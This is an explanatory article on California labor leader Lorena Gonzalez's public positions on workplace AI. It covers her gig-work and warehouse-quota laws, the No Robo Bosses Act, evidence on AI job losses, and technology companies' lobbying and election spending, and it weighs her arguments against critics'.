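# Lorena Gonzalez's public statements on AI, technology companies and workers

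## Who Lorena Gonzalez is and where Gonzalez speaks about AI

Lorena Gonzalez is an American labor leader and former Democratic legislator who has led the California Federation of Labor Unions, AFL-CIO, since July 27, 2022. She is not the former Seattle city council president of the same name. Few American union leaders get as much press attention on AI. She mainly argues that people in companies decide how to use AI at work, so legislators can limit those decisions. In a 27-minute television interview, KQED's *Lorena Gonzalez on AI, Billionaires and the Future of Work* (2026), she granted that AI could bring catastrophic job loss but called that "a political decision". She wants human oversight when employers use software to discipline workers, and she wants a skilled person in the cab of a big rig even if a computer proves to be the safer driver.

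Gonzalez's views carry weight in Sacramento, the state capital, because the California Federation of Labor Unions is behind them. The federation dates from 1901, according to the Online Archive of California's *California Labor Federation AFL-CIO, circa 1927-2021; undated*, and belongs to the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of unions in the United States. The federation's *About Us* lists more than 1,300 member unions with 2.3 million members, in industries from construction to entertainment. Capitol Weekly's *California Labor*, a 2026 podcast, puts all union membership in California at 2.4 million, the most of any state. The two counts may not use the same method, but the federation clearly covers most of the state's organized workers.

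The California Federation of Labor Unions uses that size to write and campaign for bills, endorse candidates, and provide election volunteers from its membership. In August 2026 it announced endorsements in more than 150 state and federal races. Union leaders attach conditions to such support. DiFeliciantonio (2026) reported in *California politics could cause a reversal on autonomous trucks* that they pressed Democrats running for governor to break with Governor Gavin Newsom's resistance to union-backed limits on driverless trucks.

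Gonzalez has also spoken openly about union volunteers. In February 2026, union leaders held a news conference in Sacramento to press Newsom, who is widely expected to run for president, to regulate AI. Johnson (2026) covered it for CalMatters, a nonprofit news site, in *'Be on the right side of history'*. Gonzalez doubted that members would have "a lot of motivation to walk precincts", or canvass door to door, for a candidate who ignored threats to their jobs. Briefly's *Union Leaders Tell Newsom to Regulate AI if He Wants to Be President* excerpted the remark from the CalMatters coverage.

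The federation's power has limits. It cannot make unions agree with one another. In 2026 it backed Proposition 40, a one-time tax on billionaires, while the California Teachers Association and the firefighters' union opposed it. A governor who does not need the federation's help that year can also veto its bills, as Newsom repeatedly did before signing several in September 2026.

### From the San Diego labor council to the federation

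Gonzalez started in the labor movement the summer after high school, handing out food bags to striking workers for a nonprofit attached to San Diego's labor council. In *Lorena Gonzalez is ready to unionize California*, a 2022 interview with Levy Uyeda for the magazine Mic, she described what followed. After university, she did policy work, took a job in the lieutenant governor's office, and then became political director of the San Diego and Imperial Counties Labor Council, which unites the area's unions. She became its chief officer in 2008. In May 2013 she won a special election to the State Assembly, the lower house of California's legislature, and served until January 2022.

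As a legislator, Gonzalez wrote laws on paid sick leave and on overtime pay for farmworkers. Yet she told Levy Uyeda that until workers have a union and a voice on the job, "we're just playing around the edges". She later campaigned for AI laws, but she regards legislation as a partial remedy, useful mainly because most private-sector workers have no union to bargain for them.

Gonzalez's role now reaches beyond California. The Public Policy Institute of California's *Lorena Gonzalez Fletcher* lists her as national co-chair of the AFL-CIO State Federation AI Task Force. The Markup's *Fearing AI will take their jobs, workers plan a long battle against tech* (2025) describes a January 2025 meeting in Sacramento where more than 200 union members and technologists planned a response to workplace technology. The Markup reported that Gonzalez said around that time that she was working with counterparts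 in Oregon, Massachusetts, Washington and Wisconsin. They wanted laws to keep monitoring out of break rooms and bathrooms, and to make employers tell workers when they collect data about them. In August 2026 she told KQED that union leaders in Iowa had asked her how to pass similar bills.

### AB 5 and control through an app

Gonzalez traces her interest in AI to gig apps and Amazon's warehouses, where software already directed people's work, and she wrote a law about each.

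The gig apps came first. In March 2016 she announced a bill to let people who work through platforms such as Uber and Lyft negotiate as a group, with as few as ten workers able to join together. The law, she argued, "must catch up to that innovation", in words quoted by Fortune (2016). Three years later came Assembly Bill 5, or AB 5, which Newsom signed on September 18, 2019. It wrote into statute a 2018 decision of the California Supreme Court, known as *Dynamex*, on who counts as an employee. Under AB 5 a company must treat a worker as an employee unless it can show all of the following:

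- the worker is free from the company's control, both under the contract and in practice;
- the work falls outside the company's usual business;
- the worker has an independently established trade or business of the same kind.

Employees get a minimum wage, overtime, unemployment insurance and workers' compensation. Capital & Main noted that they can also join a union, which was probably a large part of the appeal for Gonzalez, given Gonzalez's view of laws without unions.

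Although nothing in the test concerns software, a ride-hailing company directs its drivers mostly through an app, so in practice the legal test of control became a test of how the app worked. Uber's reaction suggests that the company understood this. After the law passed, Uber let California drivers see destinations in advance, stopped penalizing them for turning down rides, and began trying out a feature that let them set their own fares.

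Opponents said AB 5 would raise labor costs by as much as 30% and take away the flexibility that many drivers valued. The law also affected people who had little to do with Uber. Freelance writers and musicians complained that publishers and venues would stop hiring them, and Vox Media ended contracts with about 200 freelance sports writers and editors. Gonzalez acknowledged that some freelance journalists had lost substantial income. The legislature exempted roughly 100 professions and revised the law extensively in 2020. This counts against AB 5 as a model, because a general rule written with a few technology companies in mind proved hard to limit to those companies.

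Uber, Lyft, DoorDash, Instacart and Postmates funded Proposition 22, a ballot measure that exempted ride-hailing and delivery companies from AB 5 and gave drivers a narrower set of protections, including a pay floor and a mileage payment. It passed in November 2020 with 59% of the vote. In August 2019, after the companies had threatened to spend tens of millions of dollars on a ballot measure, Gonzalez wrote on Twitter, "Just pay your damn workers!" California Globe's *California Ride-share Gig Companies Facing Takeover by Labor Unions* reproduces the post.

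Since that episode, Gonzalez has continued to argue that technology companies can buy their way out of a law they dislike. The episode also complicates her frequent claim that the public is on labor's side about AI. The one time California's voters decided a question like this directly, they sided with the companies, though after a campaign the companies paid for.

### The warehouse quota law, and whether it regulates algorithms

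Assembly Bill 701 (AB 701) followed in 2021, and Gonzalez presented it as a law about machines that manage people. She said in a statement to the Los Angeles Times that it would give warehouse workers a voice "even when their supervisor is an algorithm" (*California takes on Amazon, advancing a bill that regulates tough warehouse work metrics*, 2021). On Twitter she called it "just the beginning" of regulating Amazon and its algorithms (quoted in Bloomberg's *Amazon's Machine Bosses Are Targeted in California Legislation*). The California Governor's Office likewise announced a ban on algorithms that interfere with rest periods, bathroom breaks or safety rules (*Governor Newsom Signs Nation-Leading Legislation Expanding Protections for Warehouse Workers*, 2021), and journalists have described the law this way ever since.

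It overstates what the law does. The official guide from the California Department of Industrial Relations, *Frequently Asked questions on Warehouse Quotas (Assembly Bill 701)*, never mentions algorithms. AB 701 regulates quotas, which it defines as any standard that requires a worker to hit a set speed or quantity within a set time or risk punishment. The rules are the same whether software or a supervisor sets the quota. The preamble in the California Legislature's *Bill Text* does mention technology, in a finding that tools for tracking productivity had helped to spread quotas.

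The law covers employers with at least 100 workers at one warehouse, or 1,000 across their warehouses in the state. These employers must give each worker a written description of every quota and of the penalty for missing it. No quota may prevent a worker from taking meal and rest breaks, using the bathroom (walking time included) or following safety rules. A worker who believes a quota has broken this rule can demand its description and the last 90 days of their own work speed data, and the employer has 21 days to provide both. If the employer punishes the worker within 90 days of the first such request in a year, the law presumes retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise.

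AB 701 regulates the quota rather than the software, so nobody has to understand the software to judge whether a quota leaves workers time to walk to the bathroom. Some critics missed this advantage. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, told Bloomberg that the law would probably fail because nobody fully understands why such systems decide as they do, and their owners would find loopholes. He may be right about the loopholes.

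Enforcement looks like the law's weaker point. Sheheryar Kaoosji, who runs the Warehouse Worker Resource Center and campaigned for the bill, said in KQED's *Newsom Signs First-in-Nation Law Protecting California Workers in Retail Warehouses, Like Amazon's* (2021) that California would never have enough inspectors, and that workers who fear retaliation rarely complain. Amazon told Bloomberg that it had no quotas, only productivity metrics to identify employees who needed help. Whether a metric counts as a quota depends on what happens to workers who fall short, which is hard for outsiders to find out.

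The evidence behind the law included an analysis of Amazon's own records, supplied by Gonzalez and cited in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Warehouse distribution centers* (2021). The analysis found that Amazon's workers got hurt nearly twice as often as warehouse workers in general. Injury rates at Amazon's warehouses had also risen by 33% between 2016 and 2019. These figures show a problem at Amazon and are consistent with the claim that quotas cause injuries, but a comparison between companies cannot separate the effect of quotas from that of other differences between them. Business groups replied that employers already have enough reason to prevent injuries because they pay for them through workers' compensation. The committee's staff found that argument hard to reconcile with the rising injury rates.

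To get the bill passed, Gonzalez and her allies dropped a requirement that the state's workplace safety agency write a new standard on muscle and joint injuries. The California Chamber of Commerce then took the amended bill off its list of "job killers". Kaoosji called the result a good first step.

### How a union's bill becomes law, or doesn't

Outside groups in California often propose bills and campaign for them. Such a group is called the bill's sponsor, and the legislator who carries the bill is its author. Gonzalez was the author of AB 701 in 2021, and its sponsors were the Teamsters, the Los Angeles County Federation of Labor and Kaoosji's center. Since 2022, including in her work on AI, she has been on the sponsor's side, and sitting legislators have carried the bills that the state labor federation she leads sponsors.

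A bill goes through committees in the house where it starts, including an appropriations committee that looks at its cost, and then the full house votes on it. The other house repeats the process. If it changes the text, the first house must vote to accept the changes. The governor then signs the bill or vetoes it, usually with a published message giving reasons. Legislators can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, but in California they almost never do, so a veto normally means starting again the next year.

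The No Robo Bosses Act requires human oversight when employers use software to discipline or fire people. The federation sponsored the first version, SB 7, and Senator Jerry McNerney carried it. SB 7 passed the Assembly 45 to 17 and the Senate 28 to 9, according to his office's *CA Legislature OKs McNerney's No Robo Bosses Act*. Newsom vetoed it in 2025 and signed a successor, SB 947, in 2026.

Gonzalez told KQED that the 2026 bill she had most expected to pass never got out of the appropriations committee in its first house, and she blamed industry lobbying. The bill would have given workers a right to know what AI tools their employer uses. Gonzalez herself once chaired the Assembly's appropriations committee.

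### Where the statements come from

Gonzalez's views on AI appear in interviews, press releases, speeches and social media posts. The interviews are the best guide to her thinking because interviewers ask about things she would not raise herself. KQED's is the most useful, and Capitol Weekly's podcast has segments on AI and on Newsom's position on the federation's bills. Fast Company Middle East has a write-up of another podcast interview, about AI at work. CalMatters has followed her since before AI was the subject, and Lyons (2019) introduced a video interview about AB 5, her labor roots and her "prolific tweeting". The Los Angeles Times mostly quotes her from statements and events, as in the February 2026 story that McNerney's office reposted as *Labor unions urge Gov. Gavin Newsom, California lawmakers to rein in artificial intelligence*. A brief search found no op-ed on AI signed by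 Gonzalez and no Politico interview.

Press statements are more numerous and more uniform. In May 2026 alone the federation issued four on AI, covering a speech in Rome, two responses to Newsom and the progress of its bills. They are a reliable source for the federation's official position on a given day, but less useful for finding doubts or concessions, which tend to come out when Gonzalez is talking. When KQED asked whether AI might benefit workers, she said she was sure it could, but she wasn't convinced she had seen it happen. She had sounded warmer earlier, at the launch of a driverless-truck bill, when her title was still executive secretary-treasurer. "We like tech as long as it does good," she told the crowd, according to AJOT's *Teamsters, California Labor Federation, Lawmakers Announce New Autonomous Vehicle Legislation to Protect Workers and California Roads*.

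Gonzalez's posts on X are her bluntest statements, and Capitol Weekly mentions her online fights with opponents from Elon Musk to centrist Democrats. In a typical post from July 2025, which was not about AI, she attacked Democrats in the "abundance" movement, which favors faster building and growth, as "boys with soft hands" who look down on unions. IVN's *Lorena Gonzalez, California's Top Labor Leader, Blasts 'Anti-Labor Left' Over Abundance Movement* (2025) reported the post.

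## The argument that AI is a question of power at work

Gonzalez has made her case about AI in pieces, a line at a conference here and an interview answer there. Put in order, it runs roughly like this:

1. Much of the AI that employers bring into workplaces extends the control they already have.
2. Software can't take responsibility for punishing or firing someone, so a person has to.
3. Mass job loss would come from decisions that people make, so people can also decide against it.
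4. Workers should therefore help decide how employers use AI, through union contracts where they have them and through law where they don't.

Gonzalez seems to assume that employers won't protect workers unless workers have the power to make them. The conclusion needs this assumption, because someone could accept the rest of the argument and still want voters or regulators, rather than workers, to decide.

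Gonzalez's emphasis has shifted over time. The California Labor Federation's *Labor's 2024 Legislative Priorities Reflect the Urgency to Shape the Future* (2024) announced 17 sponsored bills. In it, she said workers should "shape the future of work" and that "we should never let robots replace us". She told KQED in August 2026 that the broader argument about job loss "took us a while".

### The old boss with new tools

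Unions, worker advocates and the University of California's labor centers convened the Making Tech Work for Workers meeting in Sacramento in January 2025. Advocates there described much of the new workplace technology as plain surveillance, which employers have always practiced. "It's the old boss with new tools," Gonzalez said, according to The Markup.

Luis, an Amazon worker who withheld his last name for fear of retribution, said that with technology tracking his movements, he felt he couldn't stop or get help with heavy objects. His back hurt too much for him to sleep well, and he became depressed. He quit, then went back because he had no other opportunities. Amazon's spokesman, Steve Kelly, replied that employees can take short breaks at any time, and that nearly every major retailer uses cameras for safety, quality and theft prevention. Kelly and Gonzalez both think this kind of monitoring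 is ordinary, but they disagree about whether that excuses it.

Gonzalez's best argument for new laws, even if the boss is the same as ever, is her example of workplace bathrooms. She told KQED that California already bars employers from making audio or video recordings there, but legislators wrote those rules for older equipment, so an employer can still use heat mapping or measure how long someone stays. She made a similar point about earbuds that read brain activity. An employer could use them to learn whether a worker is unhappy, which would be useful during a union drive. Newsom signed bills on both subjects on September 30, 2026, according to the California Federation of Labor Unions.

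These examples show that old laws have gaps, but they are weaker evidence that employers are using those gaps. Gonzalez told KQED that companies advertise bathroom monitoring tools, but she didn't name an employer that had bought one. The evidence on work speed is better, since Amazon's injury records were already a reason for her warehouse quota law.

Annette Bernhardt, who directs the UC Berkeley Labor Center, has said she worries less about AI taking jobs than about algorithms that treat people like machines. That view is closer to Gonzalez's line about the old boss than to Gonzalez's later warnings about mass unemployment.

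### Why a person should make the decision

Gonzalez has said that "bosses should have souls." In her most detailed example, Kaiser, a large health care provider, tried using AI to monitor the tone of nurses on triage calls, in which a nurse helps a patient decide whether to come in. She told KQED that Kaiser could have disciplined nurses based on the computer's analysis.

She then described her own call with a nurse after a cancer diagnosis. She was sobbing when the call began, sure she would die, and by the end they were laughing at each other's jokes. Software that checks calls for a professional tone might well have given the nurse a lower score.

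This is a good argument against scoring tone, but it is incomplete as an argument for human oversight in general, because a busy manager can approve whatever score appears on the screen and call that oversight. Gonzalez (2025) addressed this problem in a letter urging Newsom to sign SB 7, the first No Robo Bosses Act, where she pointed out that the bill would also require a human reviewer to supply corroborating evidence for the decision. How well this works depends on what counts as corroboration, and the rule would do little if a second piece of software could provide it.

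Gonzalez's argument doesn't require managers to be fairer than software. Managers can be unfair too, and The Markup noted that AI could reduce discrimination as well as automate it. But a worker can ask a manager for reasons, and a union can challenge those reasons in a grievance hearing, which is much harder to do with a score produced by software.

Gonzalez also compares trucking to aviation. She told KQED that computers have flown planes for a long time, but airlines still put two pilots in the cockpit who are skilled enough to take over when the computer fails. She would treat heavy trucks the same way. But people lose skills they seldom use, so a driver who mostly watches may be a poor backup in an emergency unless the employer also pays for regular practice.

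### Job loss and the comparison with NAFTA

Gonzalez told KQED that AI "can't replace people" and, a few sentences later, that it could cause catastrophic job loss. The two statements are consistent if she means that companies may replace skilled workers with something worse because it costs less. She argued that this happened under NAFTA, the 1994 trade agreement between the United States, Canada and Mexico. She said that elites chose to send jobs to cheaper and less skilled foreign workers, that the rich got richer, and that working-class communities in parts of the country hollowed out.

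Gonzalez said technology companies liken AI to the industrial revolution and treat unions as Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. She compares AI with NAFTA instead. The difference matters because Congress voted on NAFTA, while nobody voted on the industrial revolution. Gonzalez had already compared AI with NAFTA and deindustrialization in February 2026. The AFL-CIO had used the NAFTA comparison the previous fall in a set of principles, where it also called doing nothing about AI a choice. In May 2026 the California Federation of Labor Unions put the same idea at the top of a press release responding to Newsom's executive order on AI, saying that mass job loss "is not inevitable".

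The comparison with NAFTA is only partly right. Congress could have stopped NAFTA with one vote, but no single vote would stop companies from adopting AI, because they do so through thousands of separate decisions, many of them outside California. A state can require notice, slow some uses and make employers bear more of the cost, but it can't easily protect a California company's jobs if a competitor in another state automates and undercuts it. Politics can therefore change how fast jobs disappear and who pays for the change, but the phrase "a political decision" overstates the legislature's control.

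Gonzalez also told KQED that "we already know" computers will do skilled work less well. That is already false for some work, including a good deal of programming, and will probably become false for more. She would do better to drop the claim, because her argument doesn't need it. Even if a machine does the work well, communities can lose their jobs to it and its owners can keep most of the gains.

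### The speech in Rome

Gonzalez made the argument in May 2026 at a three-day conference on AI and the future of work at the Pontifical Gregorian University in Rome. The co-sponsors included the ambassadors of Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan, Taiwan and the United States to the Holy See. Her federation billed her as the conference's "Sole Voice for Workers".

The published program gives that description some support. For the opening morning, the Berkley Center's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026) lists clergy, two ambassadors, George Osborne of OpenAI and Noam Yuchtman of the London School of Economics, but nobody from a union. Vatican City State's *The AI and the Future of Work* names many of the same speakers. Gonzalez isn't on the Berkley Center's list either, though the conference also had panels on other days, some by invitation only.

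In Rome Gonzalez appealed to the dignity of work and acknowledged that technology can benefit workers. The appeal suited the audience, since the program included a talk called "The Flourishing Worker and the Dignity of Work" by Paolo Benanti, a priest who teaches at the university. It also extends her case beyond money. A government could answer the complaint that owners keep the money from AI by taxing them and sending everyone a check, but someone who thinks work itself gives people dignity won't accept the check as a full replacement.

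But not all work is dignified. Luis's job at Amazon, as he described it, was one a person might be glad to see a machine take, provided they had a better job to go to. Gonzalez's concession that technology can help workers is consistent with this, though she sounded more doubtful by August.

### What the job figures can and can't settle

National figures had not shown catastrophic job loss by late 2026. US unemployment was 4.0% in November, according to the trade publication HRD America, though payrolls shrank by 6,000.

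The most quoted count of AI layoffs comes from the investment bank Goldman Sachs. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reported 208,000 job cuts blamed on AI and 319,000 new construction jobs from building data centers. Unions see work for their members in building data centers, but they fault both political parties for failing to protect workers from AI, according to Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026).

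Goldman's count of layoffs since May 2023 averages about 5,000 a month. Wilkins (2026) noted in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* that the monthly figure was only about 1,200 in October 2026. Goldman's analysts see the harm mainly in marketing, graphic design, customer service and technology, with young technology workers especially exposed. In late October they also reported effects in finance, telecommunications and administrative services.

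The 208,000 figure is weak evidence for either side because it depends on what employers choose to announce. The Chinese financial news site 中财网, in *高盛AI报告* (2026), pointed out that the count covers only public announcements that name AI as a reason. It therefore misses companies that stop hiring junior designers or that let people go without explaining why. It may also include layoffs that had little to do with AI, since a company with weak sales might prefer to tell investors that it has become more efficient.

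The same site reported that employers now mostly cite market and economic conditions instead. October's low figure could mean that fewer people lost their jobs to AI, or that fewer employers were willing to say so. SB 951, one of the bills Newsom signed in September, requires employers to tell workers more about layoffs caused by AI and orders a state study. The study may be more useful than the notices, which will probably still rely on the employer's account of the cause.

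Forecasts of job losses are more worrying than the counts. According to Lichtenberg's *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (2026), Joseph Briggs of Goldman estimates that AI could displace one in 11 workers and finds that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns. If Briggs is right, a calm job market offers little reassurance. But a forecast of delayed layoffs is also hard to disprove before the next recession. Skeptics quoted in Lichtenberg's *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (2026) think bosses keep workers for reasons that have little to do with output. If so, many of the predicted layoffs may never happen.

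The best support for Gonzalez's NAFTA comparison is what happens to the people who do lose jobs. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reported that workers aged 35 and older fare worst, and that finding a new job takes about five weeks longer. Such losses can do lasting harm to some people while barely changing the national unemployment rate.

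Officials and scholars haven't settled AI's net effect on jobs. Lisa Cook, a governor of the US central bank, said in a February 2026 speech published by the Federal Reserve that AI would probably be the latest case of "creative destruction", in which new technology destroys some jobs and creates others. She also expressed caution about AI's general adoption. Her colleague Christopher Waller rejected gloomy job forecasts the same month, according to Allwork.Space's *Fed's Waller Calls AI "Unsettling" For Workers* (2026). Nate Persily, a Stanford law professor, said in ABC7 News' *CA eyes AI regulation as Newsom orders new workforce protections* (2026) that "the jury is still out" on whether AI will eliminate more jobs than it creates. These views weaken confident predictions of catastrophe but are consistent with Gonzalez's claim that policy will affect the outcome, and Persily himself thinks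 government has a part to play in easing the transition.

### What Gonzalez means by "existential"

Gonzalez usually uses the word "existential" when talking about people's livelihoods. She went further in October 2025, saying that unregulated AI "poses an existential threat to workers, the public and humanity". People who work on AI safety would take this to mean human extinction, or something close to it.

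She probably didn't mean that. The occasion was the launch of the AFL-CIO's Workers First Initiative on AI, which SHRM's *AFL-CIO Launches Workers First Initiative on AI* dates to October 15, and her next sentence was about protecting working people. The initiative has eight principles:

- stronger labor rights and more collective bargaining;
- guardrails against harmful uses of AI at work;
- copyright protection for creative workers;
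- training designed with unions;
- a role for workers in AI research and development;
- transparency and legal liability;
- high standards for the AI that governments buy;
- protection of civil rights and democracy.

None of the eight deals with an AI system that escapes human control or helps someone build a weapon. The AFL-CIO does want developers and employers to test systems before and during use, whistleblowers to be protected, and AI companies to be liable when their products harm workers or the public. Supporters of laws against catastrophic risk want similar things, so the two groups could be allies on some bills.

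It is unclear whether Gonzalez has sought such an alliance. In 2024, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from the most powerful AI models. Gonzalez's statements on workplace AI don't show whether she supported the bill, and it was not among the 17 bills her federation announced that April. She told KQED that the federation had begun its work on AI by "staying in our lane", which meant focusing on working people and jobs.

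### Contracts first, and law for everyone else

Union representatives at the Sacramento conference all urged workers to bargain over AI. Grocery workers were preparing to challenge self-checkout in their 2025 contract talks, and nurses were preparing to contest tools that they say can interfere with their duty to patients. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, chief negotiator for the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, wanted contracts and legislation to support each other. A union would win a protection in bargaining and then ask legislators to extend it, and a good law would strengthen the union's position in the next negotiation.

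Unions have a fair amount of contract language to work from. *Negotiating Tech* (Kresge, 2025), a searchable inventory from the UC Berkeley Labor Center, contains technology provisions from more than 175 agreements, collected after a review of over 500 contracts. Kresge offers them as information rather than as model language. These figures don't show that about a third of all union contracts cover technology, since nothing suggests that the 500 are a representative sample.

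Many of the provisions are about procedure. Kresge told Technically, in *automation meets arbitration*, that workers want notice before a new system arrives, information about how it works and a formal role in discussing its use. Other clauses cover retraining, job protection and limits on surveillance. She said unions have bargained over technology for decades, but newer agreements more often name particular tools, including generative AI.

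A right to notice is much weaker than a right to refuse. A union that learns of a new scheduling system 60 days early can object, propose changes and perhaps embarrass the company, but the company may still install the system unless the contract prevents it. The inventory is good evidence that bargaining over AI is practical, but it can't show how often bargaining changed what an employer did.

Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026) is more useful for judging how common such clauses are. In its survey, about 38% of union members said their contract had at least one provision on automated management or surveillance. This relies on members knowing their contracts, which many probably don't. Most of the union members surveyed did not report such a provision, and a much larger number of workers have no union.

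Gonzalez therefore backs bills, and she prefers statutes to rules written by state agencies. Two California agencies were drafting rules on workplace AI at the time of the conference, but she told The Markup that such rules take too long to finish and enforce. Her example was the fight over heat protection at work, which had lasted most of a decade. Statutes can be slow too, and the No Robo Bosses Act became law only on the second attempt. An agency can revise a rule without going back to the legislature, which matters if Persily is right that AI laws seem outdated within two months.

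### Whether limits on AI cost productivity and jobs

The best case against Gonzalez starts from the fact that rising productivity makes higher pay possible over the long run. If the state makes companies keep people in jobs that machines could do, goods cost more and those people can't move to work where they would add more. These losses are harder to see than a driver losing a job, because nobody can identify the people who would have worked at a business that never opened. Persily expects AI to create jobs that nobody has thought of yet and to help small businesses thrive, and Waller expects people to use it to raise productivity.

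Gonzalez replied in her letter on SB 7 that the bill "does not ban" automated systems or new technology at work. It would set limits so that a person oversees the decisions that matter most to workers. Liz Shuler, the AFL-CIO's president, likewise rejects what she calls a "false choice" between competitiveness and workers' rights.

This is a good answer for discipline and firing. An employer can keep the software and most of its benefits, and pay for some of a manager's time whenever someone's job is at stake. The cost would rise with the number of decisions, but a company that fires too many people to afford a review of each case has problems besides the cost of review.

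The answer doesn't cover everything her federation has asked for. Its 2024 package included a bill requiring a human safety operator in heavy driverless trucks and another barring public agencies from contracting out call centers to firms that use AI in place of California workers. Those bills would directly limit how much labor a machine could save, so a trucking company, for example, would have much less reason to buy a self-driving system if it still had to pay a driver.

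Here Gonzalez has to rely on the example of NAFTA and argue that cheaper freight isn't worth it if owners get the savings and drivers' towns bear the losses. Many people would agree with her. But an economist could agree about the harm to those towns and still prefer to allow self-driving trucks, tax the savings and spend the revenue on the drivers.

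## The attack on technology companies' money and lobbying

Gonzalez blames the failure of AI bills on technology companies and their owners, who she says buy enough political influence to stop rules the public wants. In a February 2026 remark published on the California State Senate website, she referred to "Big Tech billionaires that are trying to buy our government". In August she told KQED that many elected officials are "so afraid of this billionaire class", and that billionaires openly say they are targeting politicians who want guardrails on AI.

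Public records show that the companies spend a lot but can't show that the money killed any particular bill. Gonzalez was less certain when KQED asked why Newsom and Xavier Becerra, the Democratic candidate for governor, opposed a tax on billionaires. She said she didn't know whether it was fear or whether they "just really think it's bad policy".

### What the companies spend

Organizations that hire lobbyists in California must report the cost to the state every quarter. CalMatters' *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026) has figures for technology companies in 2025. CalMatters (2025) covers the largest spenders of 2024, including unions, and Jefferson Public Radio (2023) has older figures for Gonzalez's federation.

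| Organization | Period | Lobbying in California |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google | 2024 | about $10 million |
| Meta | 2025 | at least $4.6 million |
| Google | 2025 | more than $3.5 million |
| Service Employees International Union (SEIU) | 2024 | nearly $3.4 million |
| California Teachers Association | 2024 | more than $3.1 million |
| California Federation of Labor Unions | 2021–22 | $877,000 |
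| Anthropic | 2025 | more than $200,000 |
| OpenAI | 2025 | more than $155,000 |

Meta's lobbying total was its highest since it started lobbying in Sacramento in 2010. But all groups together reported spending roughly $540 million on lobbying in 2024, a figure that includes some double counting, and the two biggest unions spent nearly as much as Google did in 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI spent very little by comparison.

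The technology companies' advantage is in campaign money. Meta gave more than $25 million to 44 California committees in 2025, including $20 million to one it had created to support candidates who favor fewer AI regulations. In early February 2026, it put another $65 million into committees for pro-AI candidates, according to CalMatters, though some of it may go to races outside California. Meta also spent $5.9 million on lobbying in Washington in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

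Most of the election money goes through outside groups because California caps direct donations to a legislative candidate at $5,900 per election. Outside groups can spend unlimited amounts on advertisements and mail, provided they don't coordinate with the candidate. *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* (Johnson and Kimelman, 2026) found that technology interests supplied at least 20% of contributions to the outside groups active in legislative races. Large donors included Google, Meta, Uber, the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen and Google's co-founder Sergey Brin. Total spending on those races had passed $128 million by October 29, up from $74.2 million in 2022.

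After the election, *Voters rebuked Elon Musk, but not California billionaires' spending in down-ballot races* (Wolffe, 2026) put Silicon Valley's spending on legislative races at $50 million or more. Grow California, funded mainly by Larsen and the investor Tim Draper, spent $24 million. California Leads, funded mostly by Meta and Google, spent $17 million.

Meta also made 34 "behested payments", which are donations to nonprofits at a politician's request, worth $1,245,000 in 2025. Newsom requested some of them, and legislators of both parties requested others. Newsom's spokesperson, Izzy Gardon, said such gifts are public and don't influence state decisions. Suspicion is reasonable because the payments let a company please an official without donating to a campaign, but they aren't proof of a favor in return.

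### The companies' reply, and what unions spend

The technology industry says it is advocating for itself like any other interest group. Meta said its money would help elect candidates of either party who "support and defend the American tech industry". On this view, the companies help elect politicians who already agree with them, which is also how unions describe their endorsements.

The comparison with unions is fair. In 2021–22 Gonzalez's federation spent nearly $2.7 million on campaigns. LAist reported that unions have given sitting legislators at least $22 million since 2020, and that at least six legislators are former union officials or have close ties to labor. By June 2026 Transparency USA listed a $5 million committee, sponsored by SEIU's state council, for a single candidate for governor. Unions also supply volunteers, and these totals don't include the full value of their work.

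Unions also succeed often in the legislature. SEIU and the teachers' association got the outcome they wanted on nearly 70% of the bills on which they took a position in 2023–24, compared with about 60% for corporate lobbying. LAist reports 67% for Gonzalez's federation in the same session. These rates are evidence against the idea that money keeps labor from influencing legislation. But CalMatters counted a supported bill as a success if it passed the legislature, even if the governor vetoed it, and vetoes were the federation's main problem. The rates also give minor and major bills equal weight.

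Companies also object to the content of AI laws. They say a growing volume of state rules could stifle the industry, and that broad definitions cover tools and businesses legislators never had in mind. The worry about definitions is understandable, since AB 5 applied to freelance writers as well as Uber drivers. The other common complaint is that companies have to follow different rules in each state. It has some merit, given that California's legislature had more than 50 AI bills before it in a single session. But Congress is gridlocked on AI, so companies that ask legislators to wait for a national law are, for now, asking them to leave AI unregulated.

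### Whether the money worked

The best example supporting Gonzalez's view is an Assembly race in Orange and Los Angeles counties. In April 2026, Ada Briceño, a labor leader endorsed by the state Democratic Party, was well ahead of her nearest Democratic rival, Mark Pulido, in her own campaign's polling. Interest groups then spent $9.2 million attacking her and promoting Pulido. Most of the money came from Airbnb, Meta, Google and Larsen. Pulido advanced from the June primary and won the seat. Briceño told Wolffe that the money was "absolutely" the reason.

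Pulido was one of at least nine business-backed Democrats elected to the legislature that year, and almost all the candidates favored by the new technology-funded groups won. That record probably overstates the effect of money, since groups prefer to back candidates with a good chance of winning. KQED's *Across California, Big Tech Spending Led to Election Wins* cites analysts who said the groups mostly succeeded by boosting Democrats in safe Democratic districts. Voters there were choosing between two members of the same party, often with little information beyond the advertising.

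The spending didn't work everywhere. Jackie Elward, a labor organizer running for an Assembly seat north of San Francisco, won even though a group funded by two Silicon Valley billionaires spent nearly $4 million supporting her opponent. KQED's *In This North Bay Assembly Race, Big Tech and Labor Battle* describes dozens of volunteers, mostly union members, gathering in a park to knock on doors for her. Gonzalez recommends this method. She told KQED in August that billionaires will always outspend unions, so union members should get friends and relatives to ask "who paid for that?" about every political advertisement.

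In *Tech Bet Big on California — and Voters Shrugged*, written after the June primary, Smith (2026) called the technology industry the loser, a judgment that the November election made look premature. But the column supports another of Gonzalez's claims, that wealthy donors want to weaken unions as well as AI rules. Smith wrote that Larsen, Brin and other executives had been open about wanting to reduce labor's influence.

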